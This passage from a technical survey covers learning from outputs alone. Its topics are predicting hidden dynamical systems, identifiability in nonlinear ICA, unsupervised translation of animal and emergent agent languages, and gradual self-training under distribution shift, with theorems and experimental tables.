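A sender who endlessly repeats a fixed list of d numbers in order is perfectly observable, because a listener who knows the list can always work out the sender's place in it from d consecutive outputs. But a listener who doesn't know the list can't predict a number they have never heard, so they must hear the whole list once and memorise it. Dogariu and colleagues call this kind of sender a permutation system. All but one or two of its d components are oscillations that never fade, and its Q* grows at least as fast as 2^d. In their test with 16 hidden variables, the original spectral filtering made no progress, while OSF learned the system but took a very large number of steps.

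Once the listener has heard the list, a short memory may be enough to find their place in it. In a list of 1,024 random coin tosses, a sequence of about 20 outputs usually occurs at only one position. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version for hidden Markov models, where the system moves at random among n hidden states and each state produces outputs with fixed probabilities. A predictor that uses only the last (log n)/ε outputs can come within ε, on average, of one that knows the system and remembers every past output. For 1,024 states and an average error of 0.1 bits, that is 100 outputs.

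This works because a badly predicted output must carry information about the hidden past. The past contains at most log n of information about the future, so there can't be many badly predicted outputs before the recent outputs contain most of that information. But the listener also has to learn what usually follows each possible window, and the number of windows grows exponentially with their length. With two possible outputs, there are about 10³⁰ windows of length 100. Sharan and colleagues show that no efficient learner can avoid this exponential growth in general if a conjecture about the hardness of certain logical puzzles is right.

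Cryptography gives a starker example. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a sender has a hidden seed of d bits and emits the generator's bits one at a time as +1 or −1, returning to the first bit after the last. The hidden state consists of the seed and the current position in the string, and it evolves deterministically under fixed rules.

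A listener who always guesses 0 has an average error of 1. Dogariu and colleagues prove that until the string repeats, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better, even if it knows the generator. A better predictor could be used to test whether an unknown string came from the generator or from coin tosses, because its guesses would beat chance only on the generator's output. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, meaning generators whose output no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

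A listener with unlimited computing power could try every seed and discard those that don't fit the outputs. A 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The outputs may therefore contain all the information a listener needs, but in a form that a listener with limited computing power can't use.

### What counts as success, and what happens when the rule changes

All these bounds concern predictions of the next output, which the learner observes before predicting again. Predicting further ahead is harder because each prediction builds on earlier ones. When Dogariu and colleagues fed OSF its own predictions of the Lorenz system as if they were real outputs, the predictions consistently diverged from the true path. The version of OSF with nonlinear functions did better, following the general course of two test trajectories for 512 steps.

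Sharan and colleagues also point out that their short-memory predictor can have a low average error while missing everything that depends on the distant past. For example, a predictor could guess most words in a long story from the few before them and still be unable to predict the plot.

A good prediction also does not identify the hidden state. In the greenhouse example, a state made of today's and tomorrow's temperatures produces the same reports as one made of today's temperature and the daily rise. Any reversible change of the state's coordinates leaves the reports unchanged. OSF never estimates a state.

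The rules f and h have so far been fixed, but this framework can include a changing rule if the change is regular. Suppose the sender adds an adjustment to each report that rises and falls smoothly over the year. We can add the time of year to the hidden state and move it forward one day at a time. The enlarged system then has fixed rules, and the adjustment adds only one pair of oscillating components to learn.

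This doesn't work if the changes are unpredictable. In the wandering-temperature example, even a listener who knows every rule predicts the next report with an error variance of about 1.105. Noise in the report contributes 1, the temperature's next step contributes 0.01, and uncertainty about the current temperature contributes 0.095. *Spectral Filtering for General Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hazan, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that if the total size of such disturbances keeps growing in proportion to time, no learner's average error can go to zero.

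A single disturbance can also have lasting effects. Dogariu and colleagues describe a system in which one shock changes all d hidden variables at once, and the new values then appear in the outputs one by one. Even a learner who is told the size of the shock immediately afterwards can't tell which value comes next, so the loss is about d times the size of the shock's first visible effect. Their guarantee for linear systems allows disturbances, though the bound on the loss can then grow with Q*². Their guarantee for nonlinear systems assumes that there are no disturbances.

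If the sender changes the rule once and without warning, OSF's regression predicts less accurately because it gives data from before the change the same weight as data from after it. The listener could restart the regression at intervals, as in the previous section, since each new output reveals the error of the last prediction. Restarting can make the predictions accurate again, but the listener can't learn from this whether the rule or the hidden situation has changed.

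## Recovering meaning when only the outputs are seen

If the listener never sees the situations behind the sender's words, several accounts of those situations can fit the words equally well.

### Why outputs alone are ambiguous

Suppose the sender's rule h turns a hidden situation x into an output h(x), and let r be any reversible relabelling of the situations. In a second world, the situation is r(x), and the sender undoes the relabelling before applying h. The output there is h(r⁻¹(r(x))) = h(x), so the two worlds always produce the same outputs.

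In the thermometer example, r could flip the scale, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2 and "warm" refers to cold days. Knowing that temperatures are evenly spread doesn't help the listener tell the flipped scale from the original.

A listener who doesn't know the distribution of temperatures faces more ambiguity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example with a simulated coin that also fits the thermometer. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve. If they average 5 degrees above the threshold with a standard deviation of 10, the sender says "warm" on 69% of days. The sender also says "warm" on 69% of days if they average 1 degree above it with a standard deviation of 2, because the words depend only on the ratio of the average's distance from the threshold to the standard deviation.

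A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of outputs. This is a property of the model, so a better estimation method can't make a model identifiable. Identifiability differs from observability, which lets a listener who already knows the rules work out the hidden state. In practice, theorists accept identifiability up to a harmless relabelling, such as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

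### Separating mixed signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden signals from mixtures of them. For example, when two people speak at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. If the voices are statistically independent and don't follow bell curves, the recordings determine both voices, up to their order and loudness. This works because a sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals do, so ICA can search for the combinations of the recordings that look least like one. If both voices follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent and follow bell curves, so ICA can't distinguish them from the original voices.

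In nonlinear ICA, each recording can be any smooth function of the hidden signals, as long as the mixing as a whole is reversible. The ambiguity then returns even for signals that don't follow bell curves. Georges Darmois gave the basic construction in 1952. Suppose the sender reads a temperature and a humidity and sends two numbers, each of which depends on both readings. The listener can invent a false pair of hidden signals as follows:

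1. Use the first number sent as the first signal.
2. Among all days with the same first number, find where today's second number ranks, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Use this rank as the second signal.
3. Whatever the first number is, the ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two signals are therefore independent, and together they determine both numbers sent.

This pair meets every condition that temperature and humidity meet, although its first signal is still a mixture of the two. The listener could produce other false pairs by scrambling the two numbers in any reversible way before step 1, and can then stretch each signal to match the distribution of the true temperature or humidity. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999 and showed that infinitely many solutions fit the outputs equally well.

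### What removes the ambiguity

Darmois's construction assumes that each day's weather is drawn independently from one distribution. Real weather departs from this assumption in ways that give the listener more information.

Dependence between successive inputs can make it possible to recover the original signals. Suppose temperature and humidity each persist from day to day but don't influence each other. Today's temperature is then independent of both today's and tomorrow's humidity. The ranking trick guarantees that its two signals are independent only within a day. Its first signal mixes temperature and humidity, so it will usually be related to tomorrow's second signal, and this relation shows that the pair is false. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2017 that if the dependence over time is strong enough, and a further condition rules out bell-curve behaviour, the signals can be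 identified except for their order and a separate stretching or flipping of each.

The sources' statistics may also vary over time. If temperatures swing widely in spring and hardly at all in summer, the same unmixing has to produce independent signals in both seasons. Each additional season adds conditions that a false solution would have to meet. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, any observed variable that shifts the statistics, such as the country the data came from, can take the place of the season.

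Restricting the mapping can help too, but the restriction can easily be too strong. A mapping that preserves all small distances, for example, can only be a rotation, a reflection or a shift, so no nonlinear mappings are left.

The early theorems about changing statistics assumed that the listener knows when each season begins. Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, removed this assumption. Their model has N hidden signals and C regimes, such as seasons or weather patterns. The next regime depends at random on the current one alone. Within a regime, the signals are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family with V statistics. A bell curve has two, the signal and its square. The regime sets the parameters of these distributions, and a fixed mapping turns the N signals into N observed numbers. The theorem makes five assumptions:

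1. The matrix of transition probabilities between regimes has full rank, the process can get from any regime to any other, and it has a single long-run distribution.
2. The listener knows C, and C is at least NV + 1.
3. For some NV regimes and one further reference regime, the differences between their parameters and those of the reference form an invertible matrix.
4. The output distributions of the C regimes are linearly independent, so none is a weighted combination of the others.
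5. The mapping is one-to-one and onto.

Suppose two versions of the model produce the same distribution of output sequences. Let s and s′ be the signals that they assign to the same output, and let T list all NV statistics. Then

T(s) = W·T(s′) + b

for some invertible matrix W and some fixed vector b.

If temperature and humidity follow bell curves, N and V are both 2, so the listener needs at least five regimes. The listener still cannot determine W, b or the numbering of the regimes. W can mix temperature with humidity, but only linearly, which is far less freedom than Darmois's construction allows. Hälvä and Hyvärinen prove that the signals themselves are determined up to a linear transformation if the bell curves' means differ between regimes and the mapping is smooth enough. The listener cannot tell from the outputs which signal is called temperature.

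The proof first uses a theorem by Elisabeth Gassiat and colleagues, which recovers each regime's output distribution from the joint distribution of three consecutive outputs. It then compares the log-probability of one output in two regimes. Both log-probabilities include a term for how much the mapping stretches the space around that output. This term cancels because the mapping is the same in both regimes, which leaves a linear equation in the NV statistics. NV such equations are enough to solve for them.

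The theorem assumes that the listener knows the output distribution exactly. In simulations with five signals, 11 regimes and 100,000 time steps, the fitted model identified the current regime almost perfectly when the mapping was linear. Its accuracy was about 80% when the mapping was a two-layer neural network and 68% when it was a four-layer one.

### When the mapping moves too

In these theorems and two later extensions, the sources change while the mapping stays fixed. Song, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity*, allow each hidden signal to depend on earlier values of the others and on a hidden regime. They recover the signals up to reordering and a separate transformation of each signal, but assume that the mapping preserves volume. *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (Song,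 Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the regimes change in any pattern, provided that few signals influence each other directly and that the pattern of influence differs between regimes.

If the mapping can also move, the listener can choose a different relabelling for each day. Suppose every temperature rises by 0.01 of the scale a day while the threshold stays fixed. The sender uses the same words as if the temperatures had stayed the same and the threshold had fallen by 0.01 a day. The listener can therefore attribute the change in the words to the weather, the sender's rule or any mixture of the two.

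Part of the proof by Hälvä and Hyvärinen still works in this case. The theorem by Gassiat and colleagues doesn't depend on how the outputs arise within a regime, so a regime can include its own version of the mapping. If a known number of such regimes keep recurring and meet the first and fourth assumptions, the listener can work out each regime's output distribution and how often one follows another. But the stretching terms no longer cancel. The listener can tell that an earlier regime has returned, but not whether that regime was a cold season or a stricter use of the word "warm".

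A mapping that stays fixed for long stretches and then jumps is easier, because the theorem can apply within each stretch. But each stretch has its own undetermined W and b, so comparing meanings across a jump requires an assumption that links the two stretches.

### Translation without parallel texts

A listener who knows roughly what a sender is likely to talk about can rule out some relabellings. If the sender says "warm" mostly in July, and the listener knows that July is hot where the sender lives, then "warm" is unlikely to mean "cold".

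Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) formalize this idea in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. The learner has many texts in an unknown language, such as transcribed sperm whale calls, but no translations of them. It also has a prior, which scores how plausible any English text would be as a translation. From a family of candidate translators, it picks the one whose translations have the highest total log-plausibility. Its error is the share of texts that it translates differently from a hypothetical perfect translator. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the family includes this perfect translator.

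A language model can supply the prior, but whales don't discuss the same things as people. In an example with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" was about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence was more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one.

The prior also penalises translations whose parts don't fit together. If a translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in one paragraph, a later mention of sea turtles at the reef no longer fits. If it makes the same change everywhere, the text puts turtles in the deep ocean, which is also implausible. The translator would have to change the turtles too, and each further change risks a new contradiction.

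### A worked example in Welsh

In another example by Goldwasser and colleagues, the learner has three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

It also knows four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). It can match the words in four steps:

1. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match.
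2. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence. Only sharks eat their own kind in the English list, so *siarc* means shark.
3. *Eog* shares a sentence with *siarc*, so it means salmon. The English list has sharks eating salmon and not the reverse, so Welsh names the eater first.
4. *Bennog* is what salmon eat, so it means herring.

There are 24 ways to match three Welsh animals to four English ones, and only this one makes all three sentences true.

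Now suppose Welsh speakers never mention sharks eating sharks. The two remaining sentences describe a chain in which one animal eats a second and the second eats a third. Shark, salmon and herring fit this chain, but so do salmon, herring and mysidacea. The second reading is wrong about every animal, and a learner could not discover the mistake even by hearing the same two sentences a million times.

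### The knowledge-graph theorem

The first theorem generalises this example. The source language has r words and the target language has n, where r is at most n. Each sentence states a link between two words, such as "sharks eat salmon". A link between any two target words exists with probability p. For the corresponding source words, the link agrees with the target language with probability α, and otherwise a new random draw decides whether it exists. So α measures common ground, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Let k = pr be the average number of links leaving each source word. After m random sentences, with 99% probability, the error is at most of order

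log n/(α²k) + (1/α)·√(r log n/m),

provided that p is below 0.99.

The second term goes to zero as the learner hears more sentences, but the first doesn't depend on m. It covers ambiguities like the one in the shortened Welsh example, where two readings fit everything ever expressed in the source language.

We can see where the first term comes from by counting the evidence against a wrong translator:

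1. A correctly translated sentence states a link in the target graph with probability p + α(1 − p), and a mistranslated one with probability p. If p and α are both 0.5, these figures are 75% and 50%.
2. The gap is proportional to α, so reliably noticing it takes about 1/α² mistranslated sentences, and more if there are many rival translators to rule out.
3. There are at most n^r word-for-word translators, so ruling out all the bad ones takes about r·log n/α² mistranslated sentences.
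4. The whole language has only about rk sentences. A translator can therefore mistranslate a share of about log n/(α²k) of them and still escape detection.

This is why more complex languages need less common ground. Adding links creates more sentences that can contradict a wrong translator, without adding words to translate. If each word has four times as many links, the learner can reach the same floor with half the agreement.

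The constants in the proof are large. If n = r and both p and α are 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing for a language of 10,000 words. For 100,000 words, it guarantees an error of at most about 24%, even with unlimited data.

### The common-nonsense theorem

The second theorem assumes no words or grammar. Each text is a single unit, and a random share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, because the laws of nature rule it out. An example is "I died 3 times tomorrow". There are |Θ| candidate translators and |T| source texts before the nonsense is removed. With 99% probability, the error after m texts is at most of order

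ln|Θ|/(α·min(m, |T|)).

The reasoning resembles the calculation for a fixed threshold at the start of this report. A translator that mistranslates a share ε of texts produces nonsense on about a share αε of them, so the probability that it produces no nonsense over m texts is about e^(−αεm). Ruling out every translator this bad requires εm to be about ln|Θ|/α. The limit |T| appears because a learner that has heard every text has no more evidence to collect. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families of translators, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

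A learner given the correct translations would need about ln|Θ|/ε texts. Without them, it needs about 1/α times as many, where α is the fraction of possible texts that are nonsense. If a tenth are nonsense, it needs roughly ten times as much data, and if none are, no amount of data is enough.

Both theorems assume that the meanings stay fixed. If they drift at rate Δ but the nonsense stays the same, the window calculation for labelled examples can serve as a rough guide. It gives an error of about ln|Θ|/(αm) + mΔ, which is smallest when each term is √(Δ·ln|Θ|/α). For a translator that takes 1,000 bits to describe, with Δ = 0.000001 and α = 0.1, the best window is about 83,000 texts and the total error is about 17%. If the learner saw correct translations as labels, the error would be about 5%. In this model, a fixed prior lets a listener track a moving mapping from outputs alone, but translation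 fails at a tenth of the drift rate it could withstand with labels.

Neither theorem says how to find the best translator efficiently.

### Tests on invented languages

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both theorems on randomly generated languages. In the knowledge-graph tests, the target language had ten words and half of all possible links. A program tried every word-for-word translator, up to 3.6 million. With nine source words, errors fell as α rose from 0 to 1. With α fixed at 0.5, errors fell as the number of source words rose from one to ten. Trying every translator is practical only at this scale, since twenty words would allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ translators.

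The common-nonsense tests used 100,000 source texts, a million target texts and 100,000 candidate translators chosen at random. Each text the learner hears has a chance α of ruling out any given wrong translator. On average, fewer than one wrong translator should remain after 17 texts if α = 0.5, or after 110 if α = 0.1. The tests ran for up to 100 texts, and the average error of the surviving translators fell with more texts and more nonsense, as predicted. Because the researchers built the languages to satisfy the theorems' assumptions, these tests can't show whether whale communication satisfies those assumptions.

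The general approach had already worked for translation between human languages. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported BLEU scores of 28.1 on an English–French benchmark and 25.2 on a German–English one, achieved without any parallel sentences. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. But these languages have similar structures, and their speakers write about similar things.

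In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate a language that no human had designed. They trained pairs of AI agents to play a game in which one agent sees a photograph and sends a message of six symbols, and the other uses the message to pick that photograph out of ten. They then trained a translation system on the messages and on English photograph captions, without telling it which caption went with which message. The difficulty of the game depended on the nine wrong photographs.

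| Wrong photographs | Correct picks | Message entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine different categories | 78.4% | 7.71 | 9.21 |
| Same category as the target | 70.5% | 6.78 | 7.41 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 7.79 | 6.85 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 9.27 | 6.08 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.34 | 0.07 |

The translations often captured the main subject of a photograph but added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. The scores are low, but the same approach scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions.

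Levy and colleagues had expected more complex games to produce languages that were easier to translate, but the game with the most varied messages had the lowest score. This doesn't contradict the knowledge-graph theorem, because complexity there means more links between a fixed set of words. Varied messages may give the translator more to learn. The captions described the same kind of photographs the agents saw, so the prior was much better than any available for whales.

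Translation scores for individual photographs were uncorrelated between languages from separate runs of the game. This suggests that each pair of agents developed its own code, even though the task and photographs were the same.

### Content the receiver has no words for

Sperm whales use echolocation, for which English has few words. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might translate a conversation about it as "(something about echolocation)". They add that a better description may be possible, since some people blind from birth understand verbs about vision as accurately as sighted people do.

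Goldwasser and colleagues' main theorems require translators to be one-to-one, so they don't cover translations vague enough for two different remarks about echolocation to share. To relax this requirement, they propose scoring a translator on both how plausible its translations are and how well the original can be reconstructed from them. If plausibility is weighted too heavily, the highest-scoring translator turns every text into the likeliest sentence, such as "Hello". If reconstruction is weighted too heavily, translation becomes one-to-one again. They don't prove an error bound for the weightings in between, where even defining success is hard.

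An explanation can sometimes make up for a missing word. Suppose whales measured time in naps, and the length of a nap depended on the whale's age. A translator could explain this once and then write "I just dove for 6 naps". This works because English can describe the unfamiliar unit using minutes and ages. The theory leaves open the case where the two languages only partly overlap.

### Whether there is a correct translation to find

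The mermaid lets us define an error rate, but nobody can consult her. One could object that several translations may be equally good, or that none exists if the signals don't express anything a sentence could. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that matching the mermaid's translations doesn't guarantee a useful translation.

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a more practical standard for translating messages between AI agents. A good translation should let a person correctly infer what the agent believes and work with it successfully. Applying this standard doesn't require a perfect translator, but it does require some access to the agent's situation or the results of its actions, which a listener who sees only the outputs lacks.

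Without such access, a wrong translator can be hard to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes translating a conversation one turn at a time and checking whether the result makes more sense in its original order than shuffled. The test could expose a translator that invents a fluent sentence for each turn. It would be less useful for detecting a consistent relabelling, because a conversation can still make sense in order when two animals' names are swapped throughout.

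*AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, a sceptical commentary on animal translation, argues that generative models can produce new animal signals, but that it is very difficult to determine the context of those signals.

Asking questions can resolve ambiguities that listening can't. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) takes its name from a story, probably false, in which James Cook's expedition asked for an animal's name and wrote down the answer without knowing what question the informant had understood. In the paper's experiments, a learner had to work out invented vocabularies in 50 random simulated worlds. When it chose its own test questions, it never matched a word to the wrong thing. A further round of questions let it translate more words than a passive listener could, still without such errors.

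## Carrying an old interpretation forward step by step

A listener who once heard the sender's words together with the temperatures starts with an interpretation that was right at the time. Suppose the words then stop and only the thermometer readings continue. If the readings change slowly, the listener can try to update the old interpretation each week, using that week's guesses to learn the next week's rule. Researchers call this problem gradual domain adaptation.

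### Gradual self-training

Self-training means updating a model on new data that the model has labelled itself. The gradual version works as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label the next batch of unlabelled data. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Fit a new model to the pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch.

Suppose the sender judges warmth by the season. In the first week, the sender calls half the days "not warm", with readings between 0 and 0.2, and the other half "warm", with readings between 0.4 and 0.6. The listener puts the threshold at 0.3, in the middle of the gap. All the readings then rise by 0.05 a week, and the sender's threshold rises with them.

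After one week, the two groups lie at 0.05–0.25 and 0.45–0.65. The old threshold still labels every day correctly, and the middle of the new gap is 0.35, so the listener moves the threshold there. After six weeks the groups lie at 0.3–0.5 and 0.7–0.9, the threshold is 0.6, and the listener has made no mistakes. A listener who had kept the threshold at 0.3 would now call every day "warm" and be wrong half the time. Self-training directly on the sixth week wouldn't help this listener, because every pseudo-label would be "warm".

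### Why the error can grow exponentially

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first useful error bound for this method. They consider rules that draw a straight boundary through the inputs and try to keep every example at least a margin γ away from it. Their ramp loss is 0 for an example on the correct side and at least γ from the boundary. It rises steadily to 1 at the boundary and stays at 1 for every example on the wrong side. The theorem makes four assumptions:

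1. In every batch, some rule in the class has a loss of at most α*.
2. From one batch to the next, the inputs with each label move by at most a distance s, which is less than γ.
3. The proportions of the labels stay the same.
4. The average squared size of the inputs is at most B².

If the learner has n unlabelled examples in the new batch, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − s/γ) · old loss + α* + (4B/γ + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n.

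The first term comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels:

1. The old rule can mislabel an example after the shift only if the example was already on the wrong side or within s of the boundary. Any such example already had a loss of at least 1 − s/γ. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by 1 − s/γ. Call this share β.
2. The best rule for the new batch has a loss of at most α* on the true labels, so it has a loss of at most α* + β on the pseudo-labels. The refitted rule does at least as well on the pseudo-labels, apart from sampling error.
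3. Judging the refitted rule by the true labels instead can add another β, which makes 2β in total.

If α* is zero and data are unlimited, each step multiplies the bound by 2/(1 − s/γ). When the inputs move by half the margin, this factor is 4, so a loss of 0.1% could become 26% after four steps, and after five the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound still grows quickly with smaller steps, because the factor never falls below 2 and more steps are needed to cover the same distance. With limited data, the sampling term is also large. If B is ten times the margin, keeping this term below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 18 million unlabelled examples per step.

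Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss can double every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the exponential growth isn't only a weakness of the proof. A version with slower growth shows how this happens. Suppose the listener's threshold is 0 degrees and the margin is 1 degree. Half of all days are at −10 degrees, and the sender calls them "not warm". The sender calls the other half "warm". Most of these are at 1 degree, but some, making up 2% of all days, are at −0.4 degrees, so the listener labels them "not warm".

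Another 1% of days cool from 1 degree to 0.5. The listener could give them their full margin by lowering the threshold to −0.5, but this would contradict the pseudo-labels of the 2% at −0.4. It keeps the threshold at 0 because the loss is lower there. In the next batch the 1% cool to −0.4, and the listener mislabels them too. The pseudo-labels of these 3% can keep the threshold at 0 while another 1.5% of days cross it, which raises the mislabeled share to 4.5%, and then to 6.75% in the same way. A threshold of −5 would have labeled every day correctly throughout.

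Even if the distribution doesn't change, repeated self-training can add errors, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

### Why the learner needs regularisation and hard labels

Fitting a model to its own labels does little to change its predictions. Suppose the listener's model computes a score for each day and labels the day "warm" if the score is positive. The old model already agrees with all its pseudo-labels. If training can scale the scores freely, it can bring the loss to zero by scaling them up, without moving the threshold.

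Regularisation, which here means a limit on the size of the model's weights, prevents this. The model can then reduce the loss only by moving the threshold away from the nearest examples, towards the middle of the gap. In ordinary learning, regularisation matters less as data accumulate, but here it matters even with unlimited data because it makes the model follow the shift.

Soft labels cause a similar problem. If the old model gives a day an 80% chance of being "warm" and the new model has to match that figure, the old model already fits the labels perfectly. Hard labels round the 80% up to "warm", so the model can improve by becoming more confident, which changes its weights.

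Kumar and colleagues tested both ingredients on neural networks, using the two tasks described below. The table gives the accuracy on the final batch.

| Version | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation and hard labels | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| No regularisation | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Soft labels | 44.1% | 80.1% |

On larger samples of digits, regularisation raised the accuracy from 56% to 93% with 2,000 images and from 55% to 87% with 20,000.

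### Rotating digits and school portraits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The network learned from labelled images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, then received unlabelled images rotated by gradually larger angles. The final test used rotations of 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the network couldn't follow a particular image as it turned.

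The Portraits task was to classify photographs of American high school seniors by gender. The 2,000 oldest photographs, from 1905 to 1935, had labels. The next 14,000, up to 1969, had none. The test set was the 2,000 after those, up to 1973. In both tasks, the network discarded the 10% of each batch it was least confident about.

| Method (2020) | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 31.9% | 75.3% |
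| Self-training on the final batch only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third and fourth methods used the same intermediate images, so most of the gain on the digits came from using them in order.

In another experiment, the intermediate batches mixed images at 0 to 5 degrees with images at 55 to 60 degrees, and the share at 55 to 60 degrees rose by 5 percentage points per batch. Gradual self-training then scored 33.5%, hardly better than training on the final batch alone. Only a small share of the images changed between batches, so successive batches were similar by the measure used for the drift rate. But those images jumped by about 55 degrees, so the old model could not label them reliably. Without new labels, how far inputs move matters as well as how many of them move.

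### Bounds that add instead of multiply

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly. Let s̄ be the average distance between successive batches, measured as the average amount by which the examples, labels included, must move to turn one batch into the next. After T steps with n examples each, the error is at most

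starting error + O(T·s̄ + T/√n) + a term of about 1/√(nT), ignoring logarithms.

The proof assumes that neither the model's output nor the loss can change abruptly. The error of any given model then differs between two batches by at most a constant times the distance between the batches. Each step therefore adds to the inherited error instead of multiplying it.

This is compatible with the exponential example above, because the two theorems measure the shift differently. Kumar and colleagues count only the largest distance any data point moves, which is at most 0.9 degrees per step in that example. The average movement grows from step to step, as first 1% of the days cross the threshold, then 1.5%, then 2.25%. The linear bound includes this growth in T·s̄.

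The linear bound doesn't show that updating helps, because the same inequality applies to a listener who never updates. Without updates, the error rises by at most a constant times the distance between the first and last batches, which is at most T·s̄, and this listener's bound has no T/√n term. The evidence that updating helps comes from the experiments and from theorems with stronger assumptions, such as a clear margin.

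### How many steps to take

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe two opposing effects of adding steps. Each step adds errors from pseudo-labels, but it also adds n new examples. Shorter steps also make the old model more likely to label the next batch correctly. Wang and colleagues ran gradual self-training on four datasets with different numbers of steps, repeating each experiment 20 times. Test error first fell and then rose as they added steps.

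The theory is less helpful for choosing the number of steps. Wang and colleagues' formula takes the larger of two quantities. The first is the distance from the first batch to the last, divided by the largest allowed average step. The second is at most 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the formula amounts to taking as few steps as the limit on step size allows.

If real intermediate data are scarce, the learner can generate some. A method by He and colleagues matches inputs from two batches so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, then creates artificial examples along the line joining each pair. This assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the labels in every batch. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also construct intermediate examples in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), and note that real ones are often unavailable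 or ineffective.

### The best results since

*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on two neighbouring batches at once and gradually shifts weight from the older to the newer. The model relabels small groups of examples as it learns, instead of labelling a whole batch in advance.

In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a model of how a network's internal representations of the examples move from one batch to the next. They apply this movement to the original labelled examples and require the original classifier to still classify them correctly.

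| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| He and colleagues | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 97.6% | 87.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | 97.0% | 87.6% |

The improvement on the digits is probably smaller than it looks. The figures for gradual self-training match those in Kumar and colleagues' test of regularisation, which are lower than in their main experiment. Wang and colleagues (2025) also rotated the final digits by only 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues' comparison within one set-up is more informative. Their method scored 82% to 84% with no intermediate batch and 96% to 97% with one real intermediate batch. On Portraits, one such batch made little difference.

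In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a single intermediate batch worked best when its rotation was about halfway between the first and last. Removing the check on the original labelled examples lowered the score by 2.0 points on the digits and 2.8 on Portraits. The check covers only moved copies of the old examples, so it can't show whether the real new examples that now look like them have the same labels. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that each class largely keeps its meaning.

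### When errors stop accumulating

If the learner knows enough about the shape of the data, it can use each batch to correct mistakes it made on earlier ones. Suppose there are two labels, the inputs for each follow a round bell curve, and the curves' centres lie on opposite sides of a known midpoint. Kumar and colleagues proved that a learner who starts near the best boundary and has unlimited unlabelled data can find the best boundary again after every step. The proof requires each centre to stay at least a distance B from the midpoint and move by no more than B/4 per step.

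In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) give a more general condition. Their learner knows that every batch's distribution belongs to a particular family, such as pairs of bell curves. At each step it considers all the distributions in that family that are close to the pseudo-labelled batch, and chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case error over them.

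The total error then depends on how much of the old error carries over at each step. If at most two thirds carries over and each step adds at most a, the total never exceeds a + (2/3)a + (4/9)a + … = 3a, however many steps there are. If every step amplifies the existing error, the bound grows exponentially. For bell curves whose centres are nine standard deviations from the midpoint and move by at most three standard deviations per step, Saberi and colleagues guarantee an error of at most about 1.1% after any number of steps.

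Both results exclude shifts large enough for the two groups to swap places in one step. In unlabelled data, such a swap looks the same as no change.

### Small steps that end with the labels reversed

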